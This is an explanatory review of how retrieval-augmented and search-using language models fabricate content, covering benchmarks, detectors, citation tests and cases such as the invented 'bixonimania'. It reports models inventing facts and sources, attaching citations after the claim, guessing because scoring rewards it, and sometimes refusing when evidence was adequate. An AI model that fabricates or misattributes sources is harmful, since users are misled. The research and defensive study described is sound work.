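# Recurring fabricated content in retrieval-augmented language models and how it is detected

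## How a model answers from the web and what counts as fabrication

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It learns to make these predictions from a vast body of text collected up to some date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Most people encounter RAG in chatbots that search the web and return a few paragraphs with links.

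Answers of this kind still contain fabrications. A fabrication is content stated as fact that neither the cited source nor any other evidence supports. This includes nonexistent sources and invented details attributed to real ones. A run is one complete answer to a prompt, together with any search made for it. Some fabrications recur, which means they appear again, in identical or equivalent words, in another run, for another prompt or from another model. Both fabrication and recurrence depend on what happens between the question and the finished answer.

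Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020, joining a trained text generator to a searchable collection of documents in the hope that a model with the evidence in its prompt would have less need to invent. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, still credits RAG with combating hallucination, the field's usual word for ungrounded output. According to the report, the first public search engines to answer in prose were You.com's You Chat and the now defunct Neeva AI, followed by Microsoft's Bing Chat and others. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) accepts that retrieval substantially reduces hallucination but notes that a model can misinterpret even perfectly retrieved facts.

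### From a question to a cited answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, includes the log of a short run about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The log is a convenient example because it shows every stage.

A web search begins as ordinary model output. Given the question and a description of the search tool, the model writes either an answer or a request to the tool. Anthropic says its model Claude searches for news, prices and anything else that might have changed since training, and answers questions about established facts directly. In the log, however, Claude searches for an established fact, the birth date of a man who died in 2001, so this is more a tendency than a rule. *Web search*, OpenAI's equivalent guide, likewise describes searching as optional unless the developer forces it. A study that ran with "web search on" may therefore include answers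 for which the model never searched.

Claude then writes the query "claude shannon birth date", and the tool sends it to a search engine. A model may also write several queries for one question. The engine returns a ranked list of pages, but none of the developer guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google explains how the ranking works. The usual method for searching stored collections is better documented. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of RAG systems, describes retrievers that turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, placed so that similar meanings lie close together, and then fetch the few passages nearest the query. Because this method measures similarity of meaning, a false passage on the right subject can score as well as a true one.

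For the Shannon query, the log contains one result, a Wikipedia article, whose text then enters the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once. Long results rarely enter in full. OpenAI lets developers choose a low, medium or high amount of search text and caps the window for web search at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Its reasoning models can also open a page and search for a phrase in it. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool have Claude write and run a small program that filters the results before they reach the window. Any of these cuts can remove the sentence that answers the question. The model may also fail to use relevant text that does reach the window, since models frequently overlook material in the middle of a long input, as Mishra and colleagues note.

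The model then answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. A citation attached to that sentence gives the address and title of the Wikipedia article and an excerpt of at most 150 characters. The excerpt includes Shannon's dates of birth and death but breaks off partway through a list of his occupations, without mentioning Petoskey. The birthplace is correct, but a reader must open the article to find evidence for it.

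Other companies attach citations a little differently. Google's software records the character positions where each cited sentence begins and ends. In a worked example from Google, it links the first sentence of a two-sentence answer about the 2024 European football championship to an Al Jazeera page and the second to a UEFA page. OpenAI returns inline citations for the most relevant pages and, on request, a list of every address the model consulted. All of these formats link a stretch of text to a page, but none has a field that records whether the page supports the text.

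### Why two runs differ

At each step of writing, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *q* is the question, *D* the retrieved text and *y₁, y₂, …* the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y | q, D) = p(y₁ | q, D) × p(y₂ | q, D, y₁) × p(y₃ | q, D, y₁, y₂) × …

Training fixes the function p, and the retrieved text enters only to the right of the bar, alongside the question and whatever the model has already written. With the Wikipedia article in the prompt, nearly all the probability after "April 30," should fall on 1916. If the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer, the probabilities must still add up to one, and the model relies on patterns from training, which may lead it to say it doesn't know or to give a plausible year. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives this mechanism as the reason hallucinations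 persist in tools that search the web. The mechanism explains how fabricated content can get into an answer based on search results, but not how often this happens.

The software then usually draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The model gives each candidate token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, and the software computes its probability at temperature *T* as

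pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely next token, while a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* recommends 1.0 for answers that draw on search, so the choice of each token remains partly random.

How often a fabrication recurs depends on how the model distributes probability among the possible wrong answers. Suppose the retrieved pages omit a date and the model gives three wrong years probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. Two independent runs on the same pages will both produce the most likely wrong year 36 percent of the time, and will agree on some wrong year 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). The same wrong year would appear in almost every run if it had nearly all the probability, whereas runs would usually differ if the probability were spread evenly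 over many years.

### Fixed collections, live search and research agents

How much else can vary between runs depends on the kind of system. The simplest is RAG over a fixed collection, such as a firm's contracts or a set of medical guidelines. OpenAI offers a file-search tool of this kind for customers' stored documents. In the standard design, the retriever fetches a set number of passages once and the model answers from them. If the collection and query don't change, the passages should stay the same, and the variation comes from how the model writes the answer. The weakness is that the system cannot pause to request missing information when the passages are inadequate, a limitation that Mishra and colleagues stress.

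A search-augmented model can query the live web while answering. The evidence it finds varies because pages change and the user's location can alter the results. The number of searches also depends on the question. Anthropic says one to three is typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparisons. OpenAI lets developers switch off live access and use only cached or indexed pages, which would reduce some of this variation during testing.

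A deep research agent runs many searches in sequence and writes a long report with citations. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a repeated cycle of planning, searching and reading before the agent produces a report. It estimates that a typical task uses about 80 queries, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, and that most tasks should finish within 20 minutes. The larger version of the agent may use up to 160 queries. Deep research differs from ordinary web search in degree, and OpenAI has described an intermediate arrangement in which a reasoning model searches, examines the results and then either searches again or stops.

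Mishra and colleagues formalize the loop. The system keeps a working memory *M*, which initially holds only the user's question. At step *t*, the model samples an action from a distribution π(a | *Mₜ*). The action may be a search, a piece of reasoning, the use of another tool, or stopping. A search adds the returned text to *M*, and a piece of reasoning adds its conclusion. When the model samples "stop", it writes the final answer from everything in memory.

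The model samples its search queries, so a different word in an early query can lead to different pages and then to a different report. It also stores its intermediate conclusions in the same memory as the retrieved passages, so if it invents something at step 5, every later step may build on it as though it had come from a page.

### True of the world, or supported by the text

Researchers judge answers by two easily confused standards: factuality, which is whether a statement is true, and faithfulness, which is whether the text supplied to the model supports it.

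An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. Shao recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Because the source page did contain the story, checking the answer against it would not have caught the error.

*HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), gives an example of the opposite case. A constructed document says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where the games took place according to the document, a model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document.

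In older systems, unsupported material was nearly always false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined programs that summarized a single supplied article, without any search, and found that more than 90 percent of the information they added from outside the article was wrong. Systems that started from pretrained models, the forerunners of today's, added the largest share of true material. Current models store far more factual knowledge, so an unsupported statement is probably less likely to be false now than it was in 2020.

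The choice of standard is partly up to the researcher. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that says "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London." When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that reply a hallucination, but one who studies general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify, for every test, what counts as the truth, which part of that truth the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. On their definition, an answer contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by those rules.

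This discipline is useful, but their own RAG example shows how much the result depends on the rules. In that example, the retrieved documents are assumed to be correct and override whatever the model learned in training. On the open web, that rule would have counted the claim about the bees as correct.

### Errors that are not fabrications

A model can give a wrong answer without making anything up. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data end in September 2023. When asked later about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo in 2021. They don't count this as a hallucination because the answer agrees with the model's training data. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, it would be a hallucination if answers are judged against the present-day world. It is not a fabrication, because evidence for the answer exists, although that evidence is out of date. The same is true when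 a search-augmented model copies an old figure from an old page.

A reasoning error draws a wrong conclusion from correct facts. The Wikipedia excerpt on Shannon says he was born on April 30, 1916 and died on February 24, 2001. A model that only subtracted the years would report that he died at 85, but he was 84 because he died two months before his birthday. In *HalluHard*, a benchmark of citation-bearing answers in law, medicine, research and coding, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) also treat reasoning errors as a separate category, along with retrieval errors, where the system fetches irrelevant documents.

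A model may also hedge a guess. "Shannon was probably born in Detroit" suggests the wrong birthplace but does not present it as established. Liu and colleagues insist that a checker should not turn "X is likely true" into "X is true" when it breaks an answer into claims. They would check a hedged claim only if it is definite enough to test, as in "X is 70% likely".

Such cases are worth keeping apart because they need different remedies. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on games and computer terminals, makes this point about misreading a fact, reasoning badly and trusting misinformation. A newer page would fix an outdated answer, for example, but an arithmetic error calls for a calculator. Someone who sees only the finished text may not be able to tell which error occurred. A wrong age in "He died at 85" could be an arithmetic error or an invented number.

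### Reference failure and content-grounding failure

Citations let readers check an answer for two kinds of failure. A reference failure occurs when the cited source does not exist or its identifying details are wrong. A content-grounding failure occurs when the source exists but does not support what the answer attributes to it.

Suppose an answer reads "Claude Shannon was born in Detroit in 1916" and links to the Wikipedia article on Shannon. The article exists, the title is right and the link works, so the citation passes the reference check. It fails on content because the article gives Shannon's birthplace as Petoskey.

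Real cases can be harder to spot. Fan and colleagues show a claim that SimpleQA, a 2024 set of short factual questions, covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation is accurate in every detail, but the SimpleQA paper requires answers that "should not change over time". A reader would have to open the paper to find that the claim contradicts it. Fan and colleagues check each atomic claim, the smallest statement in an answer that can be checked on its own, and count it as hallucinated if either its reference or its content fails the check.

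Neither kind of failure is quite the same as fabrication. A real paper cited with the wrong year is a reference failure, but it may be only a clerical error. A true statement linked to the wrong page is a content-grounding failure, even though other evidence supports it. The Detroit sentence is a fabrication because no evidence anywhere supports it. A published failure rate will therefore tend to include some true but badly sourced claims, and it will leave out a falsehood like the claim about bees, which the cited page did contain. In the tests that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, content-grounding failures far outnumbered reference failures, even for GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 with web search on.

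## Why models still invent things after searching

Models invent less when they can search the web, but they still invent a good deal. In the February 2026 tests by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30 percent of cases with web search and 60 percent without it. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but other models made the same kinds of error in tests later in 2026. Errors can arise at any step, from deciding whether to search to choosing a citation.

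### Searches that never happen or miss the page

A question in a standard test set asks for the child of the director of the 1996 film *Mukhyamantri*. A model that answers without searching has to rely on memory, and it can produce a name that sounds right even if its training data never mentioned the director's family.

Small changes in wording can affect whether a model searches. In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested systems that choose when to search. The systems used QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a stored copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web. People rewrote each question twice without changing its meaning. In up to 55 percent of cases, at least one rewrite reversed QwQ-32B's decision about whether to search.

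Many of those reversals do no harm, since an unnecessary search mostly wastes time. Jang and colleagues therefore separately counted the cases in which a model skipped a search even though it could not answer correctly from memory. These reached 9.4 percent, with the highest rates on misspelled questions. On a set of questions that require several facts, misspellings also cut QwQ-32B's accuracy from 63.4 to 50.6 percent. Skipped searches probably explain only part of that drop, because a garbled query also retrieves worse pages. The accuracy score also doesn't separate invented answers from refusals.

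A model that searches may still miss the page it needs. If it is asked to name the child of the director of *Mukhyamantri*, a search for the film could find the director's name, but the page about the director's family may never mention the film. Mishra and colleagues point out that a single search tends to fail on such questions because the connecting page does not resemble the question. The model then has the director's name from a real page but still has to guess the child's.

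Retrievers also miss the answer on simpler questions. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 700 questions about the video game *Minecraft* whose answers were all in a stored copy of the game's wiki. Their retriever, which combined keyword search with similarity of meaning, fetched five passages for each question. For 9 percent of the questions, the passage with the answer was not among the five. The wiki copy was a tidy collection of 2,642 pages on a single subject, so miss rates on the open web could be very different.

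### Relevant pages that lack the answer

Thakur and colleagues also wrote 300 questions that the stored wiki could not answer. They froze the wiki at 31 March 2025 and asked about things that only later pages described. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The frozen pages cover leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, all of them relevant and none of them any help. (The correct answer is 4.)

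With those pages in its prompt, Gemma 4 31B answered that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, answered 8. Both numbers are fabricated, but Qwen's is easier to miss because it sounds like a correction of the user's mistake. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, since a page that doesn't mention an item is poor evidence that the item doesn't exist.

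Across 27 models, some of them tested with and without extended reasoning, the average rate of correct abstention (admitting that the answer was missing) was 17.1 percent without retrieval and 56.4 percent after a single retrieval. When the models could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, the rate fell to 46.4 percent, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5 to 69.3 percent. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then retrieved more text, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment cannot separate the effect of searching again from the effect of having more text in the prompt.

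*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. Nine models could search a stored copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Half of the 1,188 questions had no proper answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. With search, average accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8 to 27.5 percent, while the other eight lost about 2.5 points on average.

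The two results can be reconciled. A model can learn from training that tigers don't lay eggs, so searching adds little except distraction. But training can't cover an item added to a game afterwards, and finding a list of horse armor without copper may help the model detect the gap. The studies' findings on repeated searching are consistent. As Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini search more often, its accuracy leveled off after about seven searches, but its rate of correct abstention kept falling.

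Search results only partly answer many real questions. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave models short reference texts and three-part questions, some parts of which the text did not answer. One text said that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement as the applicant, but it did not explain what the payment buys. A reader could easily conclude, without support from the text, that healthcare is free for the whole family. In runs on 9 November 2026, without web search, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim for 71 percent of the unanswered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90 percent.

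Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the reference material and to point out anything the material did not cover. The rates fell to zero and 6 percent. Most of the remaining errors exaggerated claims in the text. For example, "most programmes require 6.5" became an unqualified statement that the required English score was 6.5. Such changes are hard to count. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers to covered parts under the new instruction, it flagged unsupported additions in 2 percent of them, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged such additions in 17 percent of the same answers. This was a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact rates.

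Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on retrieved passages that either lacked the answer or contained a false one. According to Mohammadi's summary, telling the models to abstain worked well when the answer was missing but not when it was false.

### Measuring whether the documents were enough

A wrong answer may mean that the model misused good documents or that the documents never contained the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates these two cases. It defines a set of documents as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and a document with a false answer can still be sufficient.

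Under the definition, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. A statement that Bob's mother was born in New York is also not sufficient to tell where Bob was born.

The researchers labeled by hand whether the documents accompanying each of 115 questions were sufficient to answer it. They deliberately included hard cases in which the text was closely related to the question but inadequate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, shown one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93 percent of the time, so they used it to label larger collections. In one of these, a standard set of multi-step questions called MuSiQue, 55.4 percent of the questions came with insufficient documents.

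The hand-labeled questions show most clearly how models respond when information is missing. Joren and colleagues used them to test 2024 models, which answered from supplied documents without live search.

| Model | Insufficient documents: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient documents: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
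| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |

When the documents were insufficient, all five models abstained at least half the time but still answered between 15 and 40 percent of the questions wrongly. There were only about 52 such questions, so GPT-4o's 15.4 percent is 8 wrong answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 40.4 percent is 21. The change in each model's error rate between sufficient and insufficient documents is more informative than the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong about eleven times as often when the documents were insufficient, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was wrong at nearly the same rate either way. Both models answered far more questions correctly when the documents were sufficient (85.7 percent for Claude and 77.8 percent for Flash),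 so better retrieval would probably have helped both, but it would have prevented wrong answers mainly for Claude.

Models can sometimes answer correctly even when the retrieved documents are insufficient. On the larger collections, the stronger models answered 35 to 62 percent of such questions correctly. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the documents supplied one fact and the model had learned the rest in training, as when a page listed a film's actresses and the question concerned a role that one of them had played in a television series. Refusing whenever documents were insufficient would lose these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its own confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10 percent.

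They also reported that retrieval made models less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 percent of questions without documents and 52 percent with them. But as Thakur and colleagues note, all of those questions had answers, so part of that drop is what retrieval is supposed to achieve. On *DeclineCraft*'s unanswerable questions, a single retrieval increased abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. The 2024 finding that models often answer wrongly from insufficient documents has held up, but the suggestion that retrieved text by itself makes them overconfident now looks too general.

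Newer models may still have this problem. Among the 27 models in *DeclineCraft*, there was no statistically significant link between correct abstention and either model size or release date, although larger models answered more questions correctly.

### Pages the model cannot open

A model can also find the right source but be unable to read all of it. Suppose a user asks how many patients left a drug trial because of side effects. The search finds the trial, but the number is in a table behind a paywall. The model can read only the abstract, where the only result given is that the drug reduced relapses. If the model invents the answer "14 patients" and cites the trial, the citation will have the correct authors, title and link, and a reader without a subscription will see nothing wrong.

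The abstract is what Joren and colleagues call insufficient context, so the model has the same choice as in their tests. But here the cited document probably does contain the answer, so a guess looks better supported than it is.

### Why guessing pays

Models tend to fill gaps with guesses even though their developers want them to be accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train and grade models.

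Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's, but it does teach the model that "was born on" precedes a date. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If *V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, they prove that

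error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The judging test mixes valid statements and random errors in equal parts, and it treats a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. δ measures how far the model's probabilities are miscalibrated at that cutoff, and it is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid statements to errors, is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that cannot tell right birthdays from wrong ones must therefore often write wrong ones. A related result implies, as a rule of thumb, that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

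"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a May 2025 test in which GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout were asked, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles, all wrong.

A finished product could still avoid inventing things, because later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" and a search could supply the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages them from saying "I don't know". Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either an error or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

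They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. Guessing then beats abstaining only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60 percent sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering and should abstain. One that is 80 percent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At exactly 75 percent, the two choices are equal. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

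Searching changes *p*, the model's chance of being right, but not how its answers are scored. Suppose a few loosely related pages raise *p* from 5 to 20 percent. Under ordinary scoring, the model should still answer, even though it would be wrong four times out of five. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, it should say that it could not find the answer.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that benchmark scoring keeps models guessing is harder to establish. Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks and did not train models under different scoring rules. Some of the 2026 results fit the claim. Gap-filling nearly disappeared when Mohammadi added a single instruction, so the models must have been able to hold back but did not do so by default. Thakur and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with Trust-Align 3B, a version that other researchers had trained to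 abstain. The rate of correct abstention was 35.7 percent for the Qwen model and 89.3 percent for Trust-Align 3B, but Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6 percent of the questions it could have answered from the wiki.

That loss helps explain why developers hesitate to heavily penalize guessing. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of how models use supplied documents, many models filled gaps with plausible but ungrounded content, and some refused to answer when the evidence was adequate. The training method also matters. When Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples in which a fifth of the answers read "I don't know", its rate of wrong answers on MuSiQue rose from 59.4 to about 75 percent.

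### When memory overrides the page

A model's answer can contradict the correct text even when that text is in the prompt. Suppose a university's page lists a minimum English score of 7.0, but the model was trained on hundreds of similar pages that listed 6.5. The model might still write 6.5.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this inside Llama 2 7B. This type of model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, including the retrieved text. It also has a feed-forward network, which earlier research identified as the main store of facts learned in training. The researchers devised one score for the attention heads and another for the feed-forward networks.

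The external context score applies to an attention head. For each token that the model writes, it takes the 10 percent of retrieved tokens to which the head attends most, averages their final hidden states into *e*, and compares the result with the new token's own final hidden state *x*:

external context score = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

One score is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, one representing the new token and the other the text the attention head was attending to. It is high when the two are close in meaning. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction, by converting the hidden state into next-token probabilities just before and after the network acts and comparing the two sets. Sun and colleagues interpret a large change as remembered content entering the answer.

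They computed both scores for answers in RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked hallucinated responses to accurate source texts. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher external context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. The feed-forward networks in later layers had higher parametric scores in the hallucinated responses. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right passage, but that the model lost the information before it finished writing.

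These are correlations, so the researchers also added noise to the heads that specialize in copying earlier text and amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions of truthful responses more than the same changes to other components did. This shows that the components matter for reproducing truthful text, but the experiment did not test whether the changes produced more hallucinations. In a second experiment, which came closer to testing this, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks whenever the two scores indicated a likely hallucination. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful than the unmodified model's.

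The combined scores were useful for detecting errors but far from decisive. Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, ReDeEP reached 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. The best competing methods in the same comparison scored 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71.

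The main doubt is whether the scores measure what their names suggest. Sun and colleagues themselves call them proxies. *LUMINA* (2025) accepts that the scores correlate with hallucination but objects that nobody had checked whether they reflect the model's use of context and memory. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that the method of turning hidden states into word probabilities is unreliable, and that the external score mixes attention to evidence with attention to the rest of the prompt. The second complaint is puzzling, because *ReDeEP*'s formula covers only the retrieved text. Both papers promote rival detectors, but *LUMINA*'s objection is fair, because a late layer could change a prediction for many reasons besides recalling a fact.

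The evidence suggests only that hallucinated responses from small Llama models released in 2023 and 2024 tended to draw less on the supplied text. It does not establish that remembered facts overrode that text in any particular answer, and much of RAGTruth consists of news summaries and descriptions of data instead of answers to questions. Models can also rely too much on retrieved text. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, notes that they tend to lean on it even when their own knowledge would have helped. This becomes dangerous when the retrieved text is false.

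### Citations chosen after the claim

A model may write a statement first and then look for a passage to cite for it, so a citation doesn't always show where the statement came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalization. The paper studies Command R+, a Cohere model whose standard prompt asks for an answer without citations and then for a version with them.

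Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with more careful controls on Qwen2.5-7B in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They gave the model five stored passages per question, with no live search. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a passage about an episode of a Batman television series and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the passage about the television episode instead, even though the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

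Citations moved in this way for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and for 14.8 and 9.1 percent on two other sets that also used Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, whose passages come from the web, the figure was 2.9 percent. The control was the original prompt, which was identical except that it lacked the four added words. The model had not cited that passage for the claim in the original, so the added words must have caused the change.

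It is less clear what the change reveals about the model. The planted words state part of the claim, and in the Ledger example they come soon after a sentence about the Joker, so a model might reasonably treat the altered passage as support. The test also cannot reveal when the model settled on its answer. It does show that a few matching words can draw a citation away from a better source. This gives a true claim a poor reference, and it could make an invented claim look sourced. For example, a made-up armor value for copper horse armor might be cited to the wiki's page on horse armor, which contains almost every word of the claim except the number.

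Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model. Those researchers had rewarded the agents for correct final answers, but not for citing the passage that supplied the answer. Two of the agents misplaced citations about as often as the original model, and the third, R-Search, did slightly worse, reaching 18.6 percent on one set. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm from the training. Khan and Bhuyan also switched off the agents' own searching so that all the models had the same evidence, and an agent that chooses its own pages may cite them differently.

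## When the retrieved page is itself false

A model can restate a page accurately and still mislead the reader because the page is false, as Google's AI Overview did with the April Fool's story about bees. Such errors can spread because people and automated publishers post AI answers online, where later searches find them.

### How a falsehood collects citations

In September 2025 Lily Ray, a consultant in search engine optimization (SEO, the business of getting pages to rank highly in search results), asked the AI search engine Perplexity for SEO news. Perplexity described a recent "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that didn't exist. The answer accurately reflected the two sources it cited. According to the marketing trade publication PPC Land, Ray followed both citations to the blogs of SEO agencies, where the false claim had originated in AI-generated posts.

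Ray (2026), in *The AI Slop Loop*, offers a theory of how such a claim spreads. A model invents a detail in one article, automated sites copy the article, and more automated sites copy those. Once a search engine indexes the copies, a search-augmented model that looks up the subject finds several pages that agree, and its answer can be used in the next article. Ray found the false update on several sites, but she only inferred that AI systems did most of the copying.

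Agreement between pages is strong evidence only if their authors worked independently. Suppose each of three writers has a 10 percent chance of making a particular mistake. If they work separately, all three will make it one time in a thousand. If two of them copy the third, all three pages will contain it one time in ten. The three passages may look much the same in a model's prompt either way.

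Some models are selective about their sources. In March 2026, while Google was rolling out a real update, Ray gave the same query to two versions of ChatGPT with search. GPT-5.3, then the free model, showed no sign of filtering its results. GPT-5.4, which required a subscription, limited some of its searches to the pages of two named specialists. This was one person's comparison on one subject, and OpenAI has since replaced both models.

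### The bixonimania experiment

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania in early 2024 to show her students how material from the web gets into language models. It supposedly caused sore, itchy eyes and pinkish eyelids in people who spent too long in front of screens. *Nature* reported the results in April 2026 under the title "Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real". According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site for studies that have not yet been peer reviewed. The server has since removed both papers.

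The team filled the papers with warnings. The condition's name ended in "mania", a psychiatric term that no eye condition would have. The lead author was called Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which roughly means "lying loser", and was listed at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. One paper stated that it was entirely made up and that its participants were fictional. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) quotes an acknowledgment to a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström says in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had expected some human filter to keep the preprints out.

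In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot answered that bixonimania "is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched. Perplexity gave a prevalence of one in 90,000 people, according to La Nación's *Inventaron una enfermedad y lograron engañar a la IA* (2026).

The chatbots gave some of these answers when asked directly about bixonimania and others when asked about discolored eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

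Bixonimania then entered the peer-reviewed medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the journal *Cureus* that November. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cites the second preprint.

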